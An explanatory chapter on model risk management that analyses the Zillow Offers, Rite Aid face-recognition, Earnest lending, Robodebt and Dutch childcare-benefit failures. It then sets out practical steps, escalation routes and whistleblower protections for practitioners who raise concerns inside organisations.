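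Shareholders who sued Zillow alleged that managers had added money to the model's prices to win more houses. The surge in purchases could have come from these additions or from a model that overestimated prices. To tell which, a reviewer would need a record of the model's estimate for each house, any manual addition and the eventual sale price. If the model valued a house at $400,000, managers added $12,000 and the house sold for $380,000, the model's estimate was $20,000 too high and the managers increased the loss by $12,000. The same records would show whether the additions were a few justified corrections or a general policy.

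A company in this business can lose money even with an unbiased model, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose the model's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 5%, and owners know exactly what their houses are worth and accept only offers above that value. The company then overpays by about 4% on the houses it buys, or $16,000 on a $400,000 house. Real owners know less, and some will take a low offer for a quick sale, so the true effect is smaller. A validator who tested the model on all houses would miss this overpayment, and should look separately at the houses whose owners accepted.

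The labour shortage probably made the forecasting problem worse. Zillow said a lack of capacity had delayed some sales until the fourth quarter. If prices move randomly, the typical forecasting error grows with the square root of time, so an error of 4% over three months becomes 5.7% over six.

The clearest management mistake was buying so many houses before knowing how the earlier purchases would resell. Whoever caused the pricing error, managers decided how many houses to buy. With the same average error on 3,000 houses, about as many as Zillow sold that quarter, the write-down would have been about $94 million. Zillow could have let purchases grow only as resales confirmed the forecasts. Somebody inside the company may have proposed this, but public accounts don't show who owned the pricing model, who validated it or what they reported.

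### Rite Aid's face recognition

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued over it in December 2023. Rite Aid settled, but said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations about face recognition, which it said concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores.

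According to the FTC (2023), Rite Aid built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people. A camera system compared the face of everyone who entered with the images on the list and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a likely match. Most entries included instructions for employees to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy before using it. The company did not ask its first supplier whether anyone else had tested it, and it signed a contract in which the supplier disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid first piloted the system in a few stores but did not measure how often the alerts were wrong. When it changed suppliers, it again got no evidence of accuracy. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed one risk, "media attention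 and customer acceptance".

Rite Aid's rules required photographs to show evenly lit faces looking straight at the camera with a neutral expression. Employees regularly broke these rules by adding blurry or dark images, many from security cameras. The company also trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

A long watchlist makes false matches much more common. Suppose the chance that two different people's faces match is one in a million, and the system compares each customer with 20,000 images. Each customer then has about a 2% chance of causing a false alert. A store with 1,000 customers a day would get about 20 false alerts a day, and employees would probably see far more of them than real matches. If the store compared customers with only 200 people from its own area, it would get about one false alert every five days.

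Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the list. An image added in the Bronx in May 2020 produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of those alerts. They marked all the recorded ones as bad matches, yet the image stayed on the list. Software could have suspended the image automatically after, say, five bad matches.

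The second supplier's system let employees record whether an alert was right. Company policy required them to do so every time, but they recorded no result for about two-thirds of alerts, too many to calculate a useful error rate. For example, if employees record results for 1,000 out of 3,000 alerts and 300 of those alerts are false, the true share of false alerts could be anywhere from 10%, if all the unrecorded alerts are right, to 77%, if they are all wrong.

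Rite Aid relied on its employees to catch the system's mistakes, but they generally couldn't see its confidence in a match, and Rite Aid's training barely mentioned false alerts, if at all. In one case, the system matched a Black woman with an image that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake. In another, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

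The FTC also alleged that the harm fell unequally. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores, but only about 40% of those with face recognition, were in areas where White people were the largest group. Alerts in mostly Black or Asian areas were more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. Rite Aid could have analysed these scores without collecting new data.

#### What the order required

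The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC also required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to have its suppliers do the same. If Rite Aid later uses another biometric security system, it must tell people when it adds them to a database or acts against them because of a match. It must also investigate their complaints and reply in writing, and stop using any such system if it can't control the risks to customers.

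Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* notes that Rite Aid must have a monitoring programme before it uses a facial recognition system. The timing matters because the first supplier's system could not record whether an alert was correct, and Rite Aid did not set up its own procedure for doing so.

Rite Aid paid no fine. An FTC spokesperson told the trade publication Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money. The deletion requirement may deter other companies more than a moderate fine would, because a company that loses its data and algorithms has to start again.

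### Earnest's lending models

Earnest Operations is an American company that mainly makes and refinances private student loans. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending models and its employees' decisions. The state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations, all of which Earnest denies, and the changes the company agreed to make.

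Earnest's refinancing model was at first a scorecard, with variables and weights that people chose because they expected them to predict default. Until September 2017 one variable was the *cohort default rate*, the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and debts could therefore get different scores because their colleges had different default rates. The attorney general alleged that using this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, and that Earnest never tested its models for such effects.

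With little effort, Earnest could have rescored past applications without the college variable and compared approval rates between groups, as the example lender's validator did for "years at current address". This basic test might have revealed a large gap, even with only estimates of applicants' race.

The attorney general also alleged that Earnest designed a later model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate decisions made in its refinancing business. A model trained on past approvals learns which applicants the company approved, and these may not be the ones most likely to repay. Even if a variable is removed from the old model, the old decisions still reflect it, so a new model trained on them can pick up the same pattern through other variables.

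Earnest also had problems with how its staff overrode the model. Its written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions to the model's recommendations. In practice, until 2018, ordinary underwriters could overrule the model on approval and price, and had no set way of recording why. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions on how to weigh them. The attorney general alleged that some applicants in similar financial positions got different results.

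When Earnest rejected an applicant, employees picked the reasons from a menu that did not always include the variables the model had used. If the real reason was missing, they chose another. This misinformed applicants and would also have misled anyone at Earnest who used the recorded reasons to check how the model behaved.

Another policy required the compliance officer to receive written confirmation that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules. According to the attorney general, the officer never received one. An internal auditor would have quickly discovered this by asking to see the last five confirmations.

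#### The settlement terms

The settlement requires many of the usual arrangements of model risk management. Earnest must:

- set up an algorithm oversight team, with a chairperson responsible for its work
- list its lending models at least once a year, with their algorithms, data, parameters, dates of use and fair-lending test results
- test the models every year and after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee
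- let anyone at the company report concerns about bias to the oversight team without suffering for it
- keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used it and, for loans it made, the repayment history
- check that every reason it gives a rejected applicant is accurate

Earnest also has to list and test its automatic rejection rules and name a steward for them. Until June 2023, one of these rules rejected any applicant who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. SR 26-2 would probably not count such a rule as a model. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office made Earnest stop using this rule and the college default rate.

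The terms don't specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable, so Earnest could run every required test and still argue about what the results mean. They also don't require the testers to be independent of the people who build the models.

The CFPB's 2026 reversal on disparate impact has since weakened part of the legal basis, because several allegations relied on the federal credit law. But the attorney general also alleged unfair and deceptive practices under Massachusetts law, which the federal change does not affect.

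### Comparing the failed controls

The entries for Rite Aid and Earnest in this table are allegations:

| Control | JPMorgan | Zillow Offers | Rite Aid | Earnest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Developer reported to a trader with an interest in a low figure | Unclear from public accounts | Head office set policies but did not make stores follow them | Nobody made sure that staff followed lending policies |
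| Inventory | Bank knew about the model | Company knew about the model | Company knew about the system but kept bad images on its watchlist | No failure alleged, but the settlement requires a list of models and rules |
| Validation | Reviewers saw the manual process but missed the formula error | Unclear from public accounts | No accuracy tests before use or during the pilot | No tests for unequal outcomes |
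| Approval | Went ahead without the promised automation | Purchases far outpaced sales | Case for expansion ignored the risk of false matches | Compliance officer never received the required confirmations |
| Monitoring | Hundreds of limit breaches did not stop the trades | True prices became known months after purchase | No result recorded for about two-thirds of alerts | No checks of underwriters' decisions for fair-lending problems |

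JPMorgan, Rite Aid and Earnest had each identified a useful control but did not make sure it was carried out. JPMorgan's reviewers wanted an automated calculation, Rite Aid had standards for photographs, and Earnest required a fair-lending confirmation. Counting how often staff followed the existing policies would have helped more than writing better ones.

None of the four companies failed because it didn't know it had the model. This doesn't show that inventories are useless, because few people know to look for a forgotten model, so its bad decisions are less likely to be investigated.

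The same problem affects every row of the table, because failures become public far more often than successes. If 80% of all new models had rushed reviews and rushing made no difference, there would still be a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that four failed models had all had rushed reviews. To find out which controls prevent failures, researchers would need to compare these companies with similar ones whose models worked, but companies rarely publish reviews of those models.

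The people who wrote these accounts also had reasons to emphasise certain facts. The FTC and the Massachusetts attorney general were making a case against the companies, and had little reason to dwell on correct alerts or fair loans. JPMorgan's task force consisted of the bank's own managers, and a spreadsheet mistake is less embarrassing for them than a lack of control over traders. The Senate subcommittee's report is a useful check on the task force's account because it relied on the bank's emails and recorded phone calls.

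In early 2012 another of JPMorgan's risk measures indicated that the traders' portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, almost exactly what it did lose. A risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". It was reasonable to suspect a calculation error, because the same measure had given a much lower figure a few weeks earlier, but the risk manager should have checked for one before dismissing the result.

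## What practitioners can do from inside

The JPMorgan risk manager received a correct warning and dismissed it. More often, data scientists, validators and product managers can see that something is wrong but have no authority to stop the model. They can still influence the people who have it, and they can do much of that work without anyone's permission.

### Six steps that need no new authority

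| Step | Decision it can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Register a model | Whether anyone reviews it | A retailer's analyst adds a forgotten script that refuses refunds to the inventory, where its rating calls for a validator |
| Write down excluded uses | Whether another team may reuse it | A hospital data scientist writes that a model of missed appointments is for sending reminders, not for double-booking |
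| Set a stopping threshold before release | Whether it stays on after bad results | The retailer will pause automatic refusals if more than 10 out of 100 rechecked ones are wrong |
| Request an outside reviewer | Whether the launch goes ahead as planned | A city's product manager asks a lawyer in another department whether a score can be the only reason to refuse housing |
| Put an objection in the record | Whether the approver accepts a known fault | A validator attaches a one-page objection to the approval papers |
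| Track harm as well as accuracy | Where the cut-off lies | A bank's data scientist reports how many genuine payments the fraud model blocked |

The hospital's exclusion matters because patients who miss appointments often lack transport or can't leave work. Double-booking them would make them wait longer on the days they do come. The data scientist can put this reason in the model card. If a clinic manager later asks for a list of likely no-shows, somebody has to approve that as a new use before the list is sent.

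A stopping threshold should be set before the results are known, like a validator's pass marks. If 5% of the retailer's refusals are wrong, the errors found in a weekly check of 100 refusals will exceed the threshold only about 1% of the time. If 15% are wrong, they will exceed it about 90% of the time. The sales director can still keep the model running after the threshold is exceeded, but will have to ask for an exception.

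An outside reviewer is more likely to agree to answer a narrow question that takes a day than to do a full review. The reviewer doesn't have to be a statistician. In both public-sector cases described below, lawyers saw the central fault, which no test of predictive accuracy would have revealed.

An objection can be shorter than a validator's finding, but it should ask for a decision by a set date. A practitioner could write, "Eighteen of 200 rejected applications had another person's credit file attached. I recommend pausing automatic rejections until we fix the matching. Please record your decision by Friday." The approver can disagree but can't later claim not to have known about the problem.

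Accuracy can hide a lot of harm when most cases are easy. Suppose a fraud model checks a million payments a month, wrongly blocks 800 and misses 200 frauds. Its accuracy is 99.9%. A higher cut-off would reduce the wrong blocks to 300 and raise the missed frauds to 260. Accuracy would rise by only 0.04 percentage points. But 500 fewer customers would have a payment wrongly blocked each month, and the 60 extra missed frauds would cost $9,000 if they averaged $150 each. The data scientist can give the committee these figures and let it choose the cut-off.

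### Missing incentives

Since about 2019, researchers have been interviewing people who do this kind of work, mostly at technology companies. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 26 practitioners in 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven volunteered for the work outside their official jobs, and many of them had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity.

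*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Their colleagues were usually friendly, but launch dates took priority, and managers rewarded results that were easy to count. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships these workers relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

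Conditions have since improved in some ways. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Those from 2023 onwards describe more jobs dedicated to responsible AI and more routine fairness testing, and at some companies good documentation now counts towards performance targets. But more than 120 of the studies, old and new, mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development.

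The most relevant recent study for deployers is *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), for which Wang, Groth and two colleagues interviewed 14 people in the EU between April and December 2025, including data scientists at large banks. One interviewee at a bank said that when a live model works badly for some groups but the business wants to keep it running, "It becomes a negotiation rather than a quality decision." Several respondents said they would block a dataset of unclear origin even under pressure from management, but another admitted they might try such a dataset to see if it helped. In one organisation, the technical and legal teams had each thought the other was in charge of reviewing procedures.

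*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 people who design or govern AI systems used to combat human trafficking. Their professions and employers influenced which concerns they noticed and could act on. Some concerns led to changes in a system, while others were narrowed or put off. The interviewees were often sincerely committed to ethical goals, so a lack of goodwill doesn't fully explain these results.

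### Checklists for show

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairness checklist developed through interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Many participants wanted a formal process because people who raised concerns without one looked like troublemakers. But some feared that teams would fill in the checklist superficially or manipulate any numerical target. The final version therefore has no pass marks and prompts teams to discuss possible harms.

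Six years later, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, found a similar divide at a startup with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, turned parts of the EU's AI Act into 14 requirements and discussed them with the developers in a workshop. The developers favoured requirements that helped users or their own work, and saw those meant for verification as box-ticking. The study covered one small company, and Jarvers was a colleague of the people he studied, but the finding suggests that a validator could present an unpopular test by showing developers a past fault it would have caught.

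Paperwork also takes time away from testing. A bank data scientist told Wang and Groth about spending weeks every year on a 200-page compliance report. Another respondent said that once lawyers had approved a design, teams felt free to do as they liked until the next big review.

### Personal risk

One participant in Madaio and colleagues' study felt like "this annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried that speaking up would damage their careers. Ali and colleagues describe a worker who had started his company's AI ethics programme and left because he expected to become a whistleblower without protection. They also found that people from marginalised groups often faced more pressure, partly because they felt most obliged to speak. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), several practitioners described fatigue from raising fairness at meetings that always ended with targets and deadlines.

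*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) reports a survey of software practitioners about ethical issues in their work. Of the 123 who said their software had such issues, 61% felt that colleagues valued their opinions on them. About a quarter could rarely or never intervene.

These studies can't show how often speaking up harms a career. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with the worst experiences may have been either the least or the most willing to talk. Most participants also worked for companies that build AI, so a hospital analyst or a credit modeller may face different risks.

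### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. It began in 2015 and covered payments as far back as 2010–11. Each payment depended on what the person had earned that fortnight, but the government often had only an annual figure from the tax office. The scheme therefore relied on *income averaging*, which spreads a year's income evenly over its 26 fortnights.

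Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims welfare for the other half. She is entitled to A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100. She earns nothing while on welfare, so she correctly gets the full amount. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, which would have entitled her to only A$100. The scheme would calculate a debt of A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, when she owes nothing.

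Officials at the Department of Human Services, which made the payments, set out the idea in June 2014. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked for legal advice. In November it learned that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to Law Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The public inquiry into the scheme found no evidence that anyone had passed this advice on to Human Services. In early 2015 officials told the minister that the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal to cabinet said it would not.

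Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of Human Services in early 2017 to warn of errors she had seen in people's debts. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). The government didn't appeal those decisions, so no higher court had to decide the question for everyone. In 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

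The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's bank and insurance supervisor. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The preface to the Commission's report, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

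Averaging caused only part of the harm. An official could have used it to decide whose payslips to check, and the woman in the example would then have lost an hour finding hers. The government instead treated the result as a debt unless the person could disprove it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Self-Employed Australia reproduces a passage in which the Commission criticises officials for also charging penalties, which required evidence that people had failed to report changes in their income. A data scientist could have measured the errors from averaging by getting payslips for 200 randomly chosen debts, but it would have taken a change of policy to stop making people disprove their debts.

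The warnings had an effect later. In 2020 the government promised to refund about 470,000 debts and settled a class action for a further A$112 million. The claimants reopened the case after evidence at the Royal Commission suggested that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In March 2026, more than 11 years after the first legal advice, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its report on six people involved.

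### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the state pays part of working parents' childcare costs. For years, the tax authority's benefits office reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small mistakes. Tens of thousands of families got into serious trouble, and many had done nothing wrong.

In 2014 the office suspected fraud and stopped payments to about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, reviewed the case in March 2017 and wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament didn't receive the memo until October 2020. That December, a parliamentary committee concluded in a report called *Unprecedented Injustice* that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also blamed parliament for the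 harsh legislation and the courts for upholding the office's strict approach. The government resigned in January 2021.

During the same period, the office was using a model that learned from past applications, scored new ones for risk and sent the riskiest to an employee for review. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the office had used applicants' Dutch or non-Dutch citizenship in the scoring, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related breaches. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the employees who reviewed high-scoring applications got no explanation of the scores.

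Palmen's memo was about a decision by a human fraud team, and the ruinous debts came from the repayment rule, though people often describe the affair as a failure of the algorithm. If a family's childcare cost €12,000, the state paid €10,000, and the parents could prove that they had paid only €1,500 of their €2,000 share, the all-or-nothing rule meant they owed the full €10,000. If the office had instead reduced the benefit in proportion to the proven costs, they would have owed about €417 (10,000 × 500 ÷ 12,000). The highest administrative court abandoned the strict interpretation in October 2019.

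The model affected who was checked, and so which families were most exposed to this rule. Removing citizenship from the score would have reduced the discrimination, but other families would still have had the same €10,000 debts. Under a milder rule, families could have afforded the debts, but the model would still have subjected non-Dutch parents to more checks. A data scientist on the project could have reported how often the model selected people from each group. The report would also have needed the average sum the office reclaimed from them to expose the larger problem.

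Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents in December 2024. Few people whose warnings go unheeded get that opportunity.

### The route upwards

A person who finds a serious fault needs to know who can act on it. Suppose a data scientist at the example lender finds the 18 wrongly attached credit files among 200 rejected applications, and the head of data science says to wait until the quarter ends. The lender rejects about 320 people every working day. If 9% of them have somebody else's credit file, the fault affects about 29 people a day, or 290 in two weeks.

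| Who | What they can do | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Give someone time to fix the matching | The manager postpones it without limiting the harm |
| Validator | Reopen the review and rate the fault as high | The model's owner ignores the rating |
| Chief risk officer | Restrict the model or switch it off | The model stays on without a repair |
| Internal audit | Check how managers handled earlier warnings and report to the board | The harm is growing faster than the audit |
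| Board | Overrule the executives | The board doesn't act, or is involved |
| Regulator | Investigate, order changes or impose penalties | |

How long to wait at each stage should depend on the amount of harm. With 29 people a day affected, it is reasonable to wait one or two days for the manager, and the data scientist could tell the validator at the same time. A weakness that affects only an internal sales forecast can wait for the next monthly meeting. People can also skip a stage if the person responsible for it caused the problem or might destroy evidence.

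Many organisations don't have a route this clear. The multinational that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied often had no single path for raising concerns about high-risk projects, and business units sometimes dealt with incidents without telling the rest of the company. A warning may also need to reach another department. In the Robodebt case, the lawyers' advice was in one department, while the people designing the scheme worked in another.

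### Which whistleblower laws protect deployers' staff

Recent AI laws mostly protect people at the companies that develop the most powerful models. Someone at a bank, shop or hospital usually has to rely on older and more general laws:

| Law | Whom and what it protects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers in any industry who report crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and similar wrongs in the public interest | A badly built model isn't enough by itself |
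| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including data protection, consumer protection and financial services; since August 2026, also the AI Act | The AI Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 |
| US Consumer Financial Protection Act | Employees of consumer-finance companies who report breaches of consumer-finance law, including to their employer | They have 180 days to complain about retaliation |
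| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud, such as fraud against shareholders | Unfair treatment of customers may not qualify |
| California SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers who work on critical safety risks | It doesn't cover companies that only use the models |

The Consumer Financial Protection Act would probably protect the example lender's data scientist if the wrong credit files led the lender to give applicants false reasons for rejection. Complaining only that the lender ignored SR 26-2 would be much riskier, because the guidance isn't law. A complaint based only on unequal approval rates has also become weaker at the federal level since the CFPB's 2026 rule on disparate impact. But California's labour code protects employees of any company who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of federal, state or local law.

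Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act has covered public servants since 2014, but it excludes mere disagreement with government policy. An official who reported that averaging broke the law could qualify for protection, but might not if they reported only that the scheme was cruel.

Anyone considering a report outside the organisation should talk to an employment lawyer first, because laws on such reports differ on whom to tell and how much evidence is needed. Copying customer records can break privacy law even if the report is justified, so it is safer to note the dates, document names and the model's inventory number, and let the regulator ask for the files.

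### Whether inside work changes decisions

The interview studies describe some successes. Rakova and colleagues found several cases in which volunteers investigated possible bias in models close to release, and their results led the company to create a full-time team. One practitioner sent screenshots of a system's bad outputs to influential colleagues to win their support. Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed got further by avoiding the word "fairness" and offering to help make a better product. That approach fails when the harmful version of the product is also the more profitable one.

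Critics argue that such work mainly makes companies look responsible. Deng and colleagues found studies in which teams worried that their reviews had become a formality, or in which companies used fairness tools for public relations. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody carried out, though the survey doesn't show what share of their recommendations this was. Robodebt is a clearer example. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and reported in April 2017 without deciding whether it was legal, and the government then cited the report in the scheme's defence.

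The research doesn't show how often either outcome occurs. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used controlled experiments, and most relied on practitioners' accounts of their own work. Successful objections are also hard to count, because teams rarely report dropping a bad variable.

Timing and money probably matter more than how well somebody argues. A data scientist has a good chance of changing a target variable in the first week of a project, when the change is easy. By the time lawyers questioned Robodebt again in 2017 and 2018, the government had counted the expected savings in its budget. Stopping the scheme would have meant finding the money elsewhere and admitting that many earlier debts were wrong.

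Practitioners can avoid endorsing decisions that others have already made. Before agreeing to review a model, they can ask what result would stop or delay its release. If nobody can name one, they can still run the tests but should sign the report as "reviewed, with objections" and refuse to let anyone describe it as an approval. If their last ten objections changed nothing, they should take the next serious fault to someone more senior, or consider whether to keep doing the reviews.
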